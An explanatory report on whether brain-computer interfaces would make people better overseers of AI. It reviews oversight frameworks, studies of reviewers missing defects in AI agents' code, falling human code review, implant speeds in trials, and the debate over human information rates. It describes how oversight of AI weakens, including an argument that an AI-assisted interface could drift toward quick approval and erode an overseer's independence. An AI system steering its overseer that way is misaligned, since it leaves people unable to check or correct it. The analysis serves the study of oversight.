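# Would high-bandwidth brain interfaces make humans better or worse overseers of AI?

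## What overseeing an AI involves, and what a brain interface could change

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system does and can approve, correct or stop it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Some technologists argue that people could keep control of advanced AI if they could exchange information with it much faster than eyes, voices and fingers allow, and that a high-bandwidth BCI might provide that speed. Whether such a device would make people better or worse overseers is an open question.

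No one has tested AI oversight through a high-bandwidth implant. Researchers know about implants mainly from medical trials and about oversight from people working at ordinary screens, so any claim about the combination is an inference. Even the research at screens has gaps, since most of it consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or of conceptual argument (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*).

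### One review, at a screen and through an implant

Suppose a programmer must approve or reject code from an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own. The code should keep a running total of a club member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's version doesn't subtract refunds but still passes the automatic checks. The programmer can read the code, run it on her own examples, or question the agent before she decides.

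In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used this task and five others in a study of 36 people who knew some Python. Each participant met two defects that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, so the overall rate would change with a different selection of defects.

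If the same programmer had an implant, electrodes could pick up her attempt to say "reject" and software could turn the signal into a command, keeping the faulty code out of the billing system without a keystroke. Something similar already exists for assigning work. Gubailovsky's Russian-language *Neuralink Shows Control of the AI Agent Grok by Thought* reports that a trial participant called up an AI agent through an implant and assigned it a task. Checking what the agent then did is a different activity, and most of it happens before the overseer has a verdict to send.

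### The five steps of oversight

A review like the programmer's has five steps:

1. Evidence about the AI's work reaches the overseer.
2. The overseer understands the evidence.
3. The overseer judges the work against their own standards.
4. The overseer signals a verdict.
5. The verdict takes effect.

Researchers who study oversight divide it in similar ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then monitor again to see what their intervention did. The paper says monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires an action that is feasible at that moment and a person with the authority and skill to take it.

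Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer has causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two are easy to overlook in a discussion of interfaces. For example, someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars may have every instrument they need and still stop paying attention during a long, dull shift.

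In 34 of the coding experiment's 43 misses, participants never obtained evidence that would have exposed the defect. In six of these reviews, they did only the compulsory check; in 23, they added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example; and in five, they investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In five other misses, the participant misread on-screen output that revealed the defect, and in the remaining four, the participant recognized the defect but did not manage to repair it. The code was open to inspection throughout, but an overseer has to know what to look for. A test that combined a charge with an equal refund, for example, would have exposed the billing error at once.

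The first step gets harder as tasks get longer, because the finished product may show little of how the agent made it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens.

### Read and write interfaces

A read interface records brain activity, a write interface changes it by stimulation, and some devices do both. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment from the audit office of the US Congress, covers only devices that read, but notes that other definitions include stimulation.

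Where a device sits doesn't determine whether it reads from the brain or writes to it. Surgeons place implanted devices in, on or near the brain, and one type goes in through a vein in the neck. Non-invasive devices, such as caps and headbands with sensors, stay outside the skull. Implants pick up stronger and more precise signals because they measure at the source, but they require surgery. UNESCO points out that wearable devices can also influence brain activity, for instance to improve concentration or regulate sleep. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review by Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), explains that the implants that turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice send nothing back into the brain.

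In a brain interface, software called a decoder turns recorded brain activity into words, cursor movements or other output. Engineers have to calibrate it to each user, and the signals drift as electrodes shift and tissue reacts. The decoder's output is an estimate of what the person meant, so it can be wrong.

Interfaces also differ in what the user has to do. *Consent in flux* distinguishes active BCIs, which require a deliberate mental task such as imagining a movement, from reactive ones, which respond to the user's attention to something external, and passive ones, which measure ongoing brain activity without any voluntary act. A programmer who attempts to say "reject" has rejected the code, whereas a passive device that detects her brief unease has recorded only a reaction, which she might have dismissed after another minute's thought.

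Set against the five steps, the two kinds of interface have very different reach:

| Step | Read interface | Write interface |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches the overseer | Indirect help: might detect lapses of attention and prompt the computer to show something again | Might deliver signals without using eyes or ears |
| The overseer understands it | Might detect confusion or mental effort | Would have to improve comprehension itself |
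| The overseer judges it | Might record a reaction | Might alter the judgment, for better or worse |
| The overseer signals a verdict | Direct help: carries the verdict to the computer | Might confirm, by a felt sensation, which verdict the computer received |
| The verdict takes effect | Might shorten the delay before a stop command | No direct role |

Only the fourth row of the read column describes something close to what implants now do in trials. The entries about attention and confusion are conjecture, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' gaze, heart rate and breathing, and found no reliable sign that someone was about to miss a defect. They did not record brain activity, which might predict misses better.

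Writing information into the brain is more speculative still. Stimulating the brain's touch area can evoke stable, precisely located sensations that help people handle objects, but Mavrych and colleagues caution that much of the evidence on such interfaces comes from single participants or very small groups. These sensations also convey far less than an overseer would need to understand forty lines of code, and no one has built an interface that can deliver that kind of evidence directly to the brain.

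Speed at the last two steps does help in some settings. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees that a factory robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker and slams the stop button. A read interface that saved a fraction of a second could matter a great deal there. It would not help if the stop button had no working connection to the robot, because a command from an implant would not reach the robot either.

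### Overseer and principal

The overseer is the human who checks the AI's work. The principal is the person or body whose wishes the AI is supposed to serve. In the billing case, the club is the principal and the programmer is the overseer. If she had written the software for her own accounts, she would have been both. Gaube and colleagues treat the human positions in their framework as roles, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system can also be one of its overseers.

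Combining roles can distort the judging step. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair and also invite only the strongest candidates. When the two duties conflict, the manager may stop wanting what a good overseer should want. A BCI would not resolve such a conflict. It connects a computer to the overseer's brain, so if the programmer misunderstands the club's refund policy, a faster link will transmit her misunderstanding more quickly.

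### Measuring better and worse

"Better oversight" can mean several things, and four of them lend themselves to measurement:

- **Errors caught:** the share of faulty work, among the work reviewed, that the overseer stops or corrects.
- **Good work rejected:** the share of sound work that the overseer wrongly turns down.
- **Coverage:** the share of the AI's total output that the overseer reviews.
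- **Independence:** the degree to which the overseer forms a judgment without influence from the AI under review.

The first two should be considered together, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two factors that determine them: sensitivity, the ability to tell bad work from good, and the criterion, the threshold for rejecting work. If *H* is the share of errors caught, *F* is the share of good work rejected, and *z* converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve, in standard deviations, then sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

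An overseer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of good work has a sensitivity, or ability to tell good work from bad, of 1.68. One who catches 60% and wrongly rejects 8% has practically the same sensitivity, 1.66, but demands more evidence of a fault before rejecting anything, and so lets through twice as many errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI tool can move this threshold without anyone noticing, because evaluations usually measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. A brain interface that made approval effortless could plausibly have the same effect.

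An overseer who reviews more of an AI's work can end up catching fewer of its errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day, 100 of them faulty, and an overseer at a screen reviews a random 200 and catches 60% of the faults among them. On average that stops 12 faulty changes. If an implant let the overseer review 400 but haste cut the catch rate to 40%, the total would rise to 16. At a catch rate of 25%, it would fall to 10. Doubling the number of reviews stops more faulty changes only if the catch rate stays above half its old value, and if the overseer keeps rejecting the same share of sound changes, the number wrongly rejected doubles too. These figures are invented, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a real interface. In its final study, a redesigned screen helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful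 effect on accuracy.

One test of independence is to record the overseer's own judgment before showing the AI's recommendation, then count how often the overseer changes it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten datasets of this general kind, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

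The same analysis compared AI advice with a procedure in which a human and the AI each decide alone and a second human settles any disagreement. Separate judgment was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall. But when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer is needed, separate judgment was about 12 points less accurate than advised judgment, partly because unaided people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Independence is worth protecting, since an overseer who merely echoes the AI adds nothing, but it does not guarantee that a person will catch the AI's mistakes.

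A BCI adds its own risk because the interface may itself contain AI. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) argues that an AI-assisted BCI could become tuned to quick acceptance and low effort while drifting away from its user's lasting preferences. The argument is conceptual and isn't backed by an experiment on oversight. If it is right, the device could raise coverage while lowering independence, and its user would notice the convenience but not the loss of independence.

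### Three kinds of proposal

Not all proposals to use BCIs for AI safety aim at the reviewer's five steps. In 2021 Robert Long sorted the proposals into three categories, and niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* uses the same ones. Enhancement would make humans smarter, for example by adding senses or extending memory and reasoning, and would help an overseer mainly with understanding and judgment. A merge would couple human and AI so closely that they act as one agent or share one set of goals. Alignment aid would use brain data to improve an AI's training, so that the system learns more about what people value or how they react to its behavior. Alignment aid might need only an interface that reads from the brain, whereas Long expected enhancement and merging to require writing to it as well.

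Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has argued that humans should merge with AI. According to *AI as IA* (2025), his reasoning is that AI will otherwise make humans obsolete. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also argued for a merge, but he defines it broadly enough to include close friendship with a chatbot.

Later, at a two-hour workshop in January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists produced a finer classification, with six groups of ideas. These included using brain signals as a reward for AI systems and emulating whole brains in software. According to the *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, participants generally ranked the approaches with the most to offer AI safety as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. They also worried that the hardware might arrive after the AI it was meant to help control.

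## How fast brain implants are in current trials

The fastest implants in current human trials let paralyzed people produce words at roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation and move a cursor about as fast as a healthy person moves a mouse. All of these devices are read interfaces, and several of the best results come from a single participant. Developers report speed in words per minute or bits per second. They calculate bits per second in more than one way, so two such figures may not be comparable.

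### How researchers score a cursor

In the usual test, a computer shows a grid of squares and highlights one at random. The participant moves the cursor there by attempting or imagining a movement, selects the square and goes on to the next. Researchers then calculate:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

Here *N* is the number of squares. Because of the logarithm, picking a square counts for more when there are more squares to choose from, and each doubling of *N* adds about one bit. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) explains that the formula subtracts errors because a person typing on a keyboard would have to select the backspace key to undo each one. The formula uses *N* − 1 because the backspace key adds nothing to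 the message.

Suppose a grid has 257 squares, and a participant makes 40 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in 60 seconds. Each selection is worth log₂(257 − 1), or 8 bits. Subtracting the 4 wrong selections from the 40 correct ones leaves 36, so the score is 8 × 36 ÷ 60 = 4.8 bits per second. Without the errors, it would have been 5.3.

Pandarinath and colleagues tested three people with paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls hand movement. Selecting squares on a 36-square grid, the participants averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. The highest rate is about 43 net correct selections a minute.

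If a screen had only two buttons, approve and reject, an overseer who pressed the right one every time would score zero under the formula, because log₂(2 − 1) is zero. The test measures how quickly and precisely someone can point, so a high score doesn't mean that a person can make good decisions any faster.

### A speech implant in daily use

The most extensive evidence comes from one man, Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control movement. His mind is clear, but few people can understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his nearly two years using an implant developed at the University of California, Davis.

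Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of Harrell's brain that controls his speech muscles. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns those sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them by looking at buttons or moving a cursor. The computer can then read the result aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice.

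Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. Before the implant, he managed 6.8 words per minute through an expert interpreter and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. The system helped him keep a full-time job.

Harrell's word accuracy was over 99% when he copied sentences from a screen while producing sound, at about 31 words per minute. Reports of the study often pair that accuracy with the 56 words per minute, but he did not achieve the two together. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, his speed rose to about 50 words per minute and his accuracy fell to 96.5%.

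His own sentences, outside the tests, were harder for the decoder. According to Card and colleagues, Harrell rated 92% of them as at least mostly correct, a figure that combines three groups:

- The decoder got 53.3% of the sentences completely right.
- Harrell corrected another 12.9% himself.
- He rated 26.1% as mostly correct and left them that way.

In written answers in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, the participant explained that "mostly correct" meant at least about two-thirds right. That is often good enough for conversation, where the other person can ask what he meant. It would be a poor standard for instructions to an AI agent, because losing the word "not" can reverse an instruction and still leave a fluent sentence.

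Harrell also pointed out that the decoder works better with more context and does worse on sentences of about three words or fewer. "Reject this" and "stop now" are that short. A designer could avoid this problem by using a click for the verdict, since the same implant can detect clicks. A click would also avoid a delay that is too long for an overseer trying to halt a factory robot. With the newer of the study's two decoders, the software took a median of 1.2 seconds to settle the wording of a sentence of under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for a longer one.

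Harrell's cursor scores depended heavily on the test. On a grid of 196 small squares, he reached 2.90 bits per second with the implant and 0.80 with an eye tracker, a camera that follows the user's gaze. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 bits per second compared with 1.67 for the implant. Designers can make an approve button as large as they like, so a device that requires no surgery might well be faster for simple verdicts.

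### Typing with attempted finger movements

Harrell is enrolled in a trial run by BrainGate, a group of US universities and hospitals that has tested brain implants since 2004. BrainGate has also developed an implant for typing. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this implant in two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury.

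Both participants had electrodes in the brain's movement area and saw an ordinary keyboard layout on a screen. Each letter corresponds to moving one finger up, down or into a curl, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis*. The participant attempts the movement, the decoder estimates the letter, and a language model adjusts the sentence. As few as 30 practice sentences were enough to calibrate the decoder.

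The participant with the spinal cord injury typed up to 22 words (110 characters) a minute, with a word error rate of 1.6%, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Word error rate is the number of words the decoder gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words the person intended. The other participant typed about 47 characters a minute at about 81% accuracy, according to Particle.news' *BrainGate Implant Lets Two People With Paralysis Type at Near-Texting Speeds*.

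The faster typist could still speak, and could probably have dictated a message several times faster than by typing it with the implant. Most potential overseers of AI can also speak, so they too would probably be faster by voice.

### Neuralink's results and regulatory status

Neuralink has published its speeds mainly through its own updates. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, scored 4.6 bits per second with a cursor in his first research session and later reached 8.0 (Neuralink, 2024). By January 2026, several participants had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that the company gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a summary of the company's update, adds that one man exceeded 10 bits per second within his first week and that participants had typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements.

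On the grid of 257 squares in the earlier example, 10 bits per second would mean 75 net correct selections a minute. That is fast, but it can only be compared loosely with Harrell's 2.90 bits per second, because his score changed so much with the grid.

Neuralink also has a speech trial called VOICE. In October 2026 the company announced that one participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The company did not specify the task type or how stable the performance was, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The trial is to enroll about six people. Its main purpose is to count harms from the device and surgery over 12 months, with speech performance as a secondary measure.

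At an error rate of 5.8%, about 70% of 20-word instructions would contain at least one error if errors struck words independently. At 1%, the share would be 18%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share of messages with errors is probably lower, but those messages are worse. Harrell described sentences that the decoder garbled completely.

Speech implants had reached similar speeds three years earlier. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026), a Chinese-language comparison of the main trials, lists two results from 2023: 62 words per minute from a Stanford team, with a 23.8% word error rate on a vocabulary of the same size, and 78 words per minute from the University of California, San Francisco. These trials involved different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Even so, top speed has hardly changed since 2023, and the progress has been mostly in accuracy and in getting the equipment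 to work at home.

In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell a device. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, Newsweek) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far and that the implant remains investigational. In its announcement, the company did not say how many people LINK would enroll or how long it would run. China has gone further and approved an implant called NEO. Regulators assess medical devices for safety and benefit to patients, so neither decision shows whether an implant would help someone supervise an AI.

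### Converting words into bits

To compare speech with cursor control, we need to estimate how much information words carry. English is highly predictable (the letter after "thank yo" is almost certainly "u"), so a rough convention is to count only one bit per character. Counting six characters per word, including the space, Harrell's 56 words per minute is 56 × 6 × 1 ÷ 60, or about 5.6 bits per second.

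*Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of implant research, reports that healthy people type 115 characters per minute on a smartphone and speak 90 to 170 words per minute. The table uses the same conversion for these figures and the trial results.

| Result | People behind the figure | Speed | Errors | Approximate bits per second |
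|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's own sentences (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 words per minute | About 8% of sentences rated incorrect | 5.6 |
| Harrell copying text aloud (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 31 words per minute | Under 1% of words | 3.1 |
| Harrell copying text silently (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 50 words per minute | 3.5% of words | 5.0 |
| BrainGate typing, faster participant (Jude and colleagues) | 1 | 22 words per minute | 1.6% of words | 2.2 |
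| Neuralink typing (Tesla North) | Not given | Up to 40 words per minute | Not given | 4.0 |
| Neuralink speech (凤凰网) | 1 | 75 words per minute | 5.8% of words | 7.5 |
| Smartphone typing, healthy people | General estimate | 115 characters per minute | Not given | 1.9 |
| Ordinary speech | General estimate | 90 to 170 words per minute | Not given | 9 to 17 |

Harrell sends information about three times as fast as a person typing on a phone, and between a third and three-fifths as fast as a person talking. This is a large improvement for Harrell, who had been limited to about seven words a minute, but a healthy overseer who used the same implant instead of talking would communicate more slowly.

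The last column is not directly comparable with the cursor scores. In the grid test, the computer chooses each target at random, so every selection counts for the full number of bits. Words count for less because much of each word is predictable. If Harrell's 5.6 characters per second were random picks from a 30-key keyboard, the grid formula would give about 27 bits per second for the same output rate.

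### The 200 bits per second in sheep

Paradromics, a company based in Texas, advertises a far higher rate, which it measured in sheep. The company's *Think Fast* reports that its Connexus implant transferred more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds.

Researchers played sequences of tones to the animals while the implant recorded activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. Software then guessed the tones from the recording. The score is the mutual information between the tones and the guesses, which measures how much a guess reduces uncertainty about the tone. With 32 equally likely tones and perfect guesses, each tone would yield 5 bits, so 40 tones a second would yield 200 bits per second.

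The test measures interface capacity, which is how much information the device can pick up from a brain when someone feeds a known signal into it. A sheep listening to tones doesn't choose a message, put it into words or notice a mistake, and those activities take up much of the time a person spends communicating. For a demonstration with text, the company assigned five tones to each letter, played the researchers' text to the sheep as tones, and converted the guesses about which tones it had heard back into writing.

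Paradromics says its rates are 10 to 20 times higher than those in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials, and 100 to 200 times higher than those of Synchron, whose implant sits inside a blood vessel. These ratios come from a competitor, and they compare its device's recording capacity in an animal with what people managed to express using the other implants. Engineers can still use the benchmark to check, before anyone has surgery, whether the hardware would limit a future user.

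The company puts transcribed human speech at about 40 bits per second. At one bit per character, that would be 400 words per minute, so the company's estimate evidently uses more bits per word than the conversion above. Dividing 200 by Harrell's 5.6 would compare figures that were calculated differently and come from different species.

A woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease received Paradromics' implant in June 2026. In September, Paradromics announced that she had answered open-ended questions and talked with her grandchildren by phone. The announcement quotes two replies that the system decoded without error. This is encouraging, but two replies are far too few to estimate an error rate.

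Matt Angle, the company's chief executive, called the project "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI" and predicted that users would be able to query and control AI models more effectively. The participant's results so far concern conversation with people.

For an emergency stop, delay matters more than the number of bits. In another demonstration, Paradromics added delays to a video game and found that the game became clumsy at 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500.

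### When the hardware fails

Neuralink's implant records through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery in 2024, many threads pulled back from his brain. As many as 870 electrodes came loose after the implant shifted up to three times as far as the company had expected, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh noticed his control of the cursor getting worse.

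Neuralink chose to change its software rather than operate again. Its engineers made the recording method more sensitive to the remaining signals and improved how the decoder turned them into cursor movements. His score recovered and then passed its original level, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second participant's 1,024 electrodes were giving signals.

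Arbaugh's recovery shows that the number of working electrodes does not determine how fast a person can communicate, since better software got more out of perhaps a sixth of the original electrodes. In the interview where he gave the estimate, Musk predicted rates of 100 or even 1,000 bits per second in the coming years. The best cursor scores his company had reported by early 2026 were a little over 10 bits per second.

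The electrodes in Harrell's brain are a different type and have lasted better. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of his four arrays could still detect nerve cells firing. But the system's wires pass through his skin to a cart of computers, which his carers need about 20 minutes to set up each day, and his accuracy varies with fatigue. A serious bug in the software that keeps the decoder calibrated also caused avoidable errors until the team fixed it on day 412, when accuracy improved immediately.

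Users can usually see when a decoder moves a cursor the wrong way or garbles a sentence. An overseer's verdicts would be harder to check if the decoder sent them straight to an AI agent, because a misread "approve" looks the same as an intended one. A confirmation screen would catch many of these mistakes, but it would use up some of the time the implant saved.

### Who takes part, and what they do

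Every trial described here aims to restore output to people who have lost it, and none tests healthy users. For example, Neuralink's British study accepts up to seven people who cannot walk and have great difficulty using a computer by hand (UCLH BRC, *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*). The risks of brain surgery are easier to justify for a person who communicates at seven words a minute than for one who can already talk and type.

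The implants in current trials also don't help people take in complex information faster. One Neuralink participant, a medical student named Sebastian, uses his implant to prepare for exams and mark up research papers, for up to 17 hours on some days. The implant moves the cursor, but he still has to read the papers with his eyes, at whatever pace he can understand them.

None of the trials includes a review task. The closest thing to one is Harrell's rating of his own decoded sentences. The decoder is an AI system, and he checked its output many thousands of times and often corrected it. But he could compare the screen with what he had meant to say, whereas the programmer who checks an agent's billing code has to work out the right answer. Harrell sometimes switched the rating off, for instance when he needed to speak quickly in an emergency, but he estimated that this affected less than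 1% of his sentences.

Having to think about content appears to slow people down. In a study by Pandarinath and colleagues, a woman with ALS typed 31.6 correct characters a minute when copying sentences but 24.4 when composing answers to questions on the same keyboard. The researchers had asked her to keep her hands as still as possible while composing, which may explain part of the gap. Copying speed is therefore a generous estimate of how fast an overseer could write a reasoned objection.

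Even a heavy user speaks through his implant for only a small part of the time it is running. At 56 words per minute, the nearly two million words that Harrell produced would take about 583 hours to say, roughly 15% of the time his system was on. The rest included time he spent using his computer and correcting text, and periods when the system was idle.

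## Whether speed of communication is what limits an overseer

A faster interface would help an overseer only if communication were the bottleneck. People propose such interfaces because AI systems can produce work faster than humans can review it.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they go into the product. The study analyzed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

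One study estimated AI's effect on output by comparing how each developer's monthly total changed after they started using AI tools with how it changed for colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and output kept rising as developers used the tools more. By April 2026, the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

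Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%. These are company-wide trends, and He and colleagues do not try to prove what caused them.

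In absolute terms, the human reviewers did more. For every 100 changes at the start there were 310 at the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, though it is hard to believe that all the extra ones did.

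In the company's records, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Perhaps much of the lost review had not been catching serious faults. But He et al. call reverts a short-term measure that can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A billing program that ignores refunds, for example, could run for months before a customer complained. This is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence about slower harm.

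This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so its output probably grew unusually fast. The decline in code review is more widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% on changes with no trace of AI, so reviewers were giving those less attention too.

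Giving reviewers AI tools has not clearly solved the problem. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of reviewing so much code. The survey cannot establish cause and effect, since interviews suggested that reviewers may turn to AI because they are already overloaded.

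All this evidence shows that people are short of time for review. It doesn't show how they spend that time, and a brain interface would help with only some of the things they might be doing.

### The estimate of 10 bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that thought itself is slow, so people would gain very little speed by communicating without their fingers. It estimates that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. This rate measures how much uncertainty a person's choices remove each second.

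Their basic example is an expert typist who copies text at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. With five characters per word and the usual one bit per character, the rate is:

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Meister used a typist as another illustration of this in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In the next second, the typist could type any one of roughly 1,000 strings of letters, and choosing one of 1,000 equally likely options takes about 10 bits. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

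A typist's fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly moving. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second.

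Other entries in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second in laboratory choice tasks to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, so 10 is best understood as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times as much, and Zheng and Meister are most interested in why that gap exists.

Zheng and Meister apply the estimate to Elon Musk, who has said of communicating with computers: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. They think people overestimate their inner speed because people could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feel as if they were having all of them.

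People also do demanding mental work one item at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves in sequence. An overseer of ten AI agents would therefore have to switch among them, and ten channels into the brain would not by themselves let that person follow ten arguments at once.

### What the critics dispute

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who has made this objection together with Andrew Pruszynski, thinks the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does. He told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Reviewing an AI's work is a conscious task, so his objection gives little reason to expect much faster review.

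Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, raised a different problem with earlier claims that humans process information at a constant rate. Those claims rested on simple choices among separate options, and the brain may handle predictable input using almost no capacity. Lam and Zénon argue that researchers should count only the information a person could not predict. This matters for oversight because a reviewer can skim the routine parts of a program, but won't be surprised that a line subtracting refunds is missing unless they expected to see it.

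*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a rate of about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) puts English conversation at about 13. The second paper used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from more than half a minute of preceding talk, and found an average of 4.04 bits per word. "Protein" is a rare word, for example, but it is not very surprising at the end of a sentence about the health benefits of fish. The higher figure makes less allowance for such context. Neither figure is an upper limit, since the 13 is an average over casual conversation and some seconds carried far more.

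The most direct reply comes from Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in high-data-rate implants. He argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a device needs to record in detail even if the message it extracts is short, just as a speed camera needs a high-resolution photograph to read the few characters on a license plate. This is a sound engineering point, and it explains why a slow typist might still benefit from thousands of electrodes.

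Angle also calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. He counts 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10. This treats every combination of positions as equally likely at each moment. Real joints move together and cannot jump from one position to another, as Angle partly acknowledges, so the true figure must be lower. His larger argument is about experience. Someone who wants to play basketball would not be satisfied with telling a robot which hoop to aim at, even if that were the only decision in the game.

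That is a good reason to build rich interfaces for people who have lost movement or sight, but a much weaker reason to build them for overseers. Angle accepts that a readout of everything a person wants to do would fit through a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959, and that more sensory input "is unlikely to raise our cognitive throughput."

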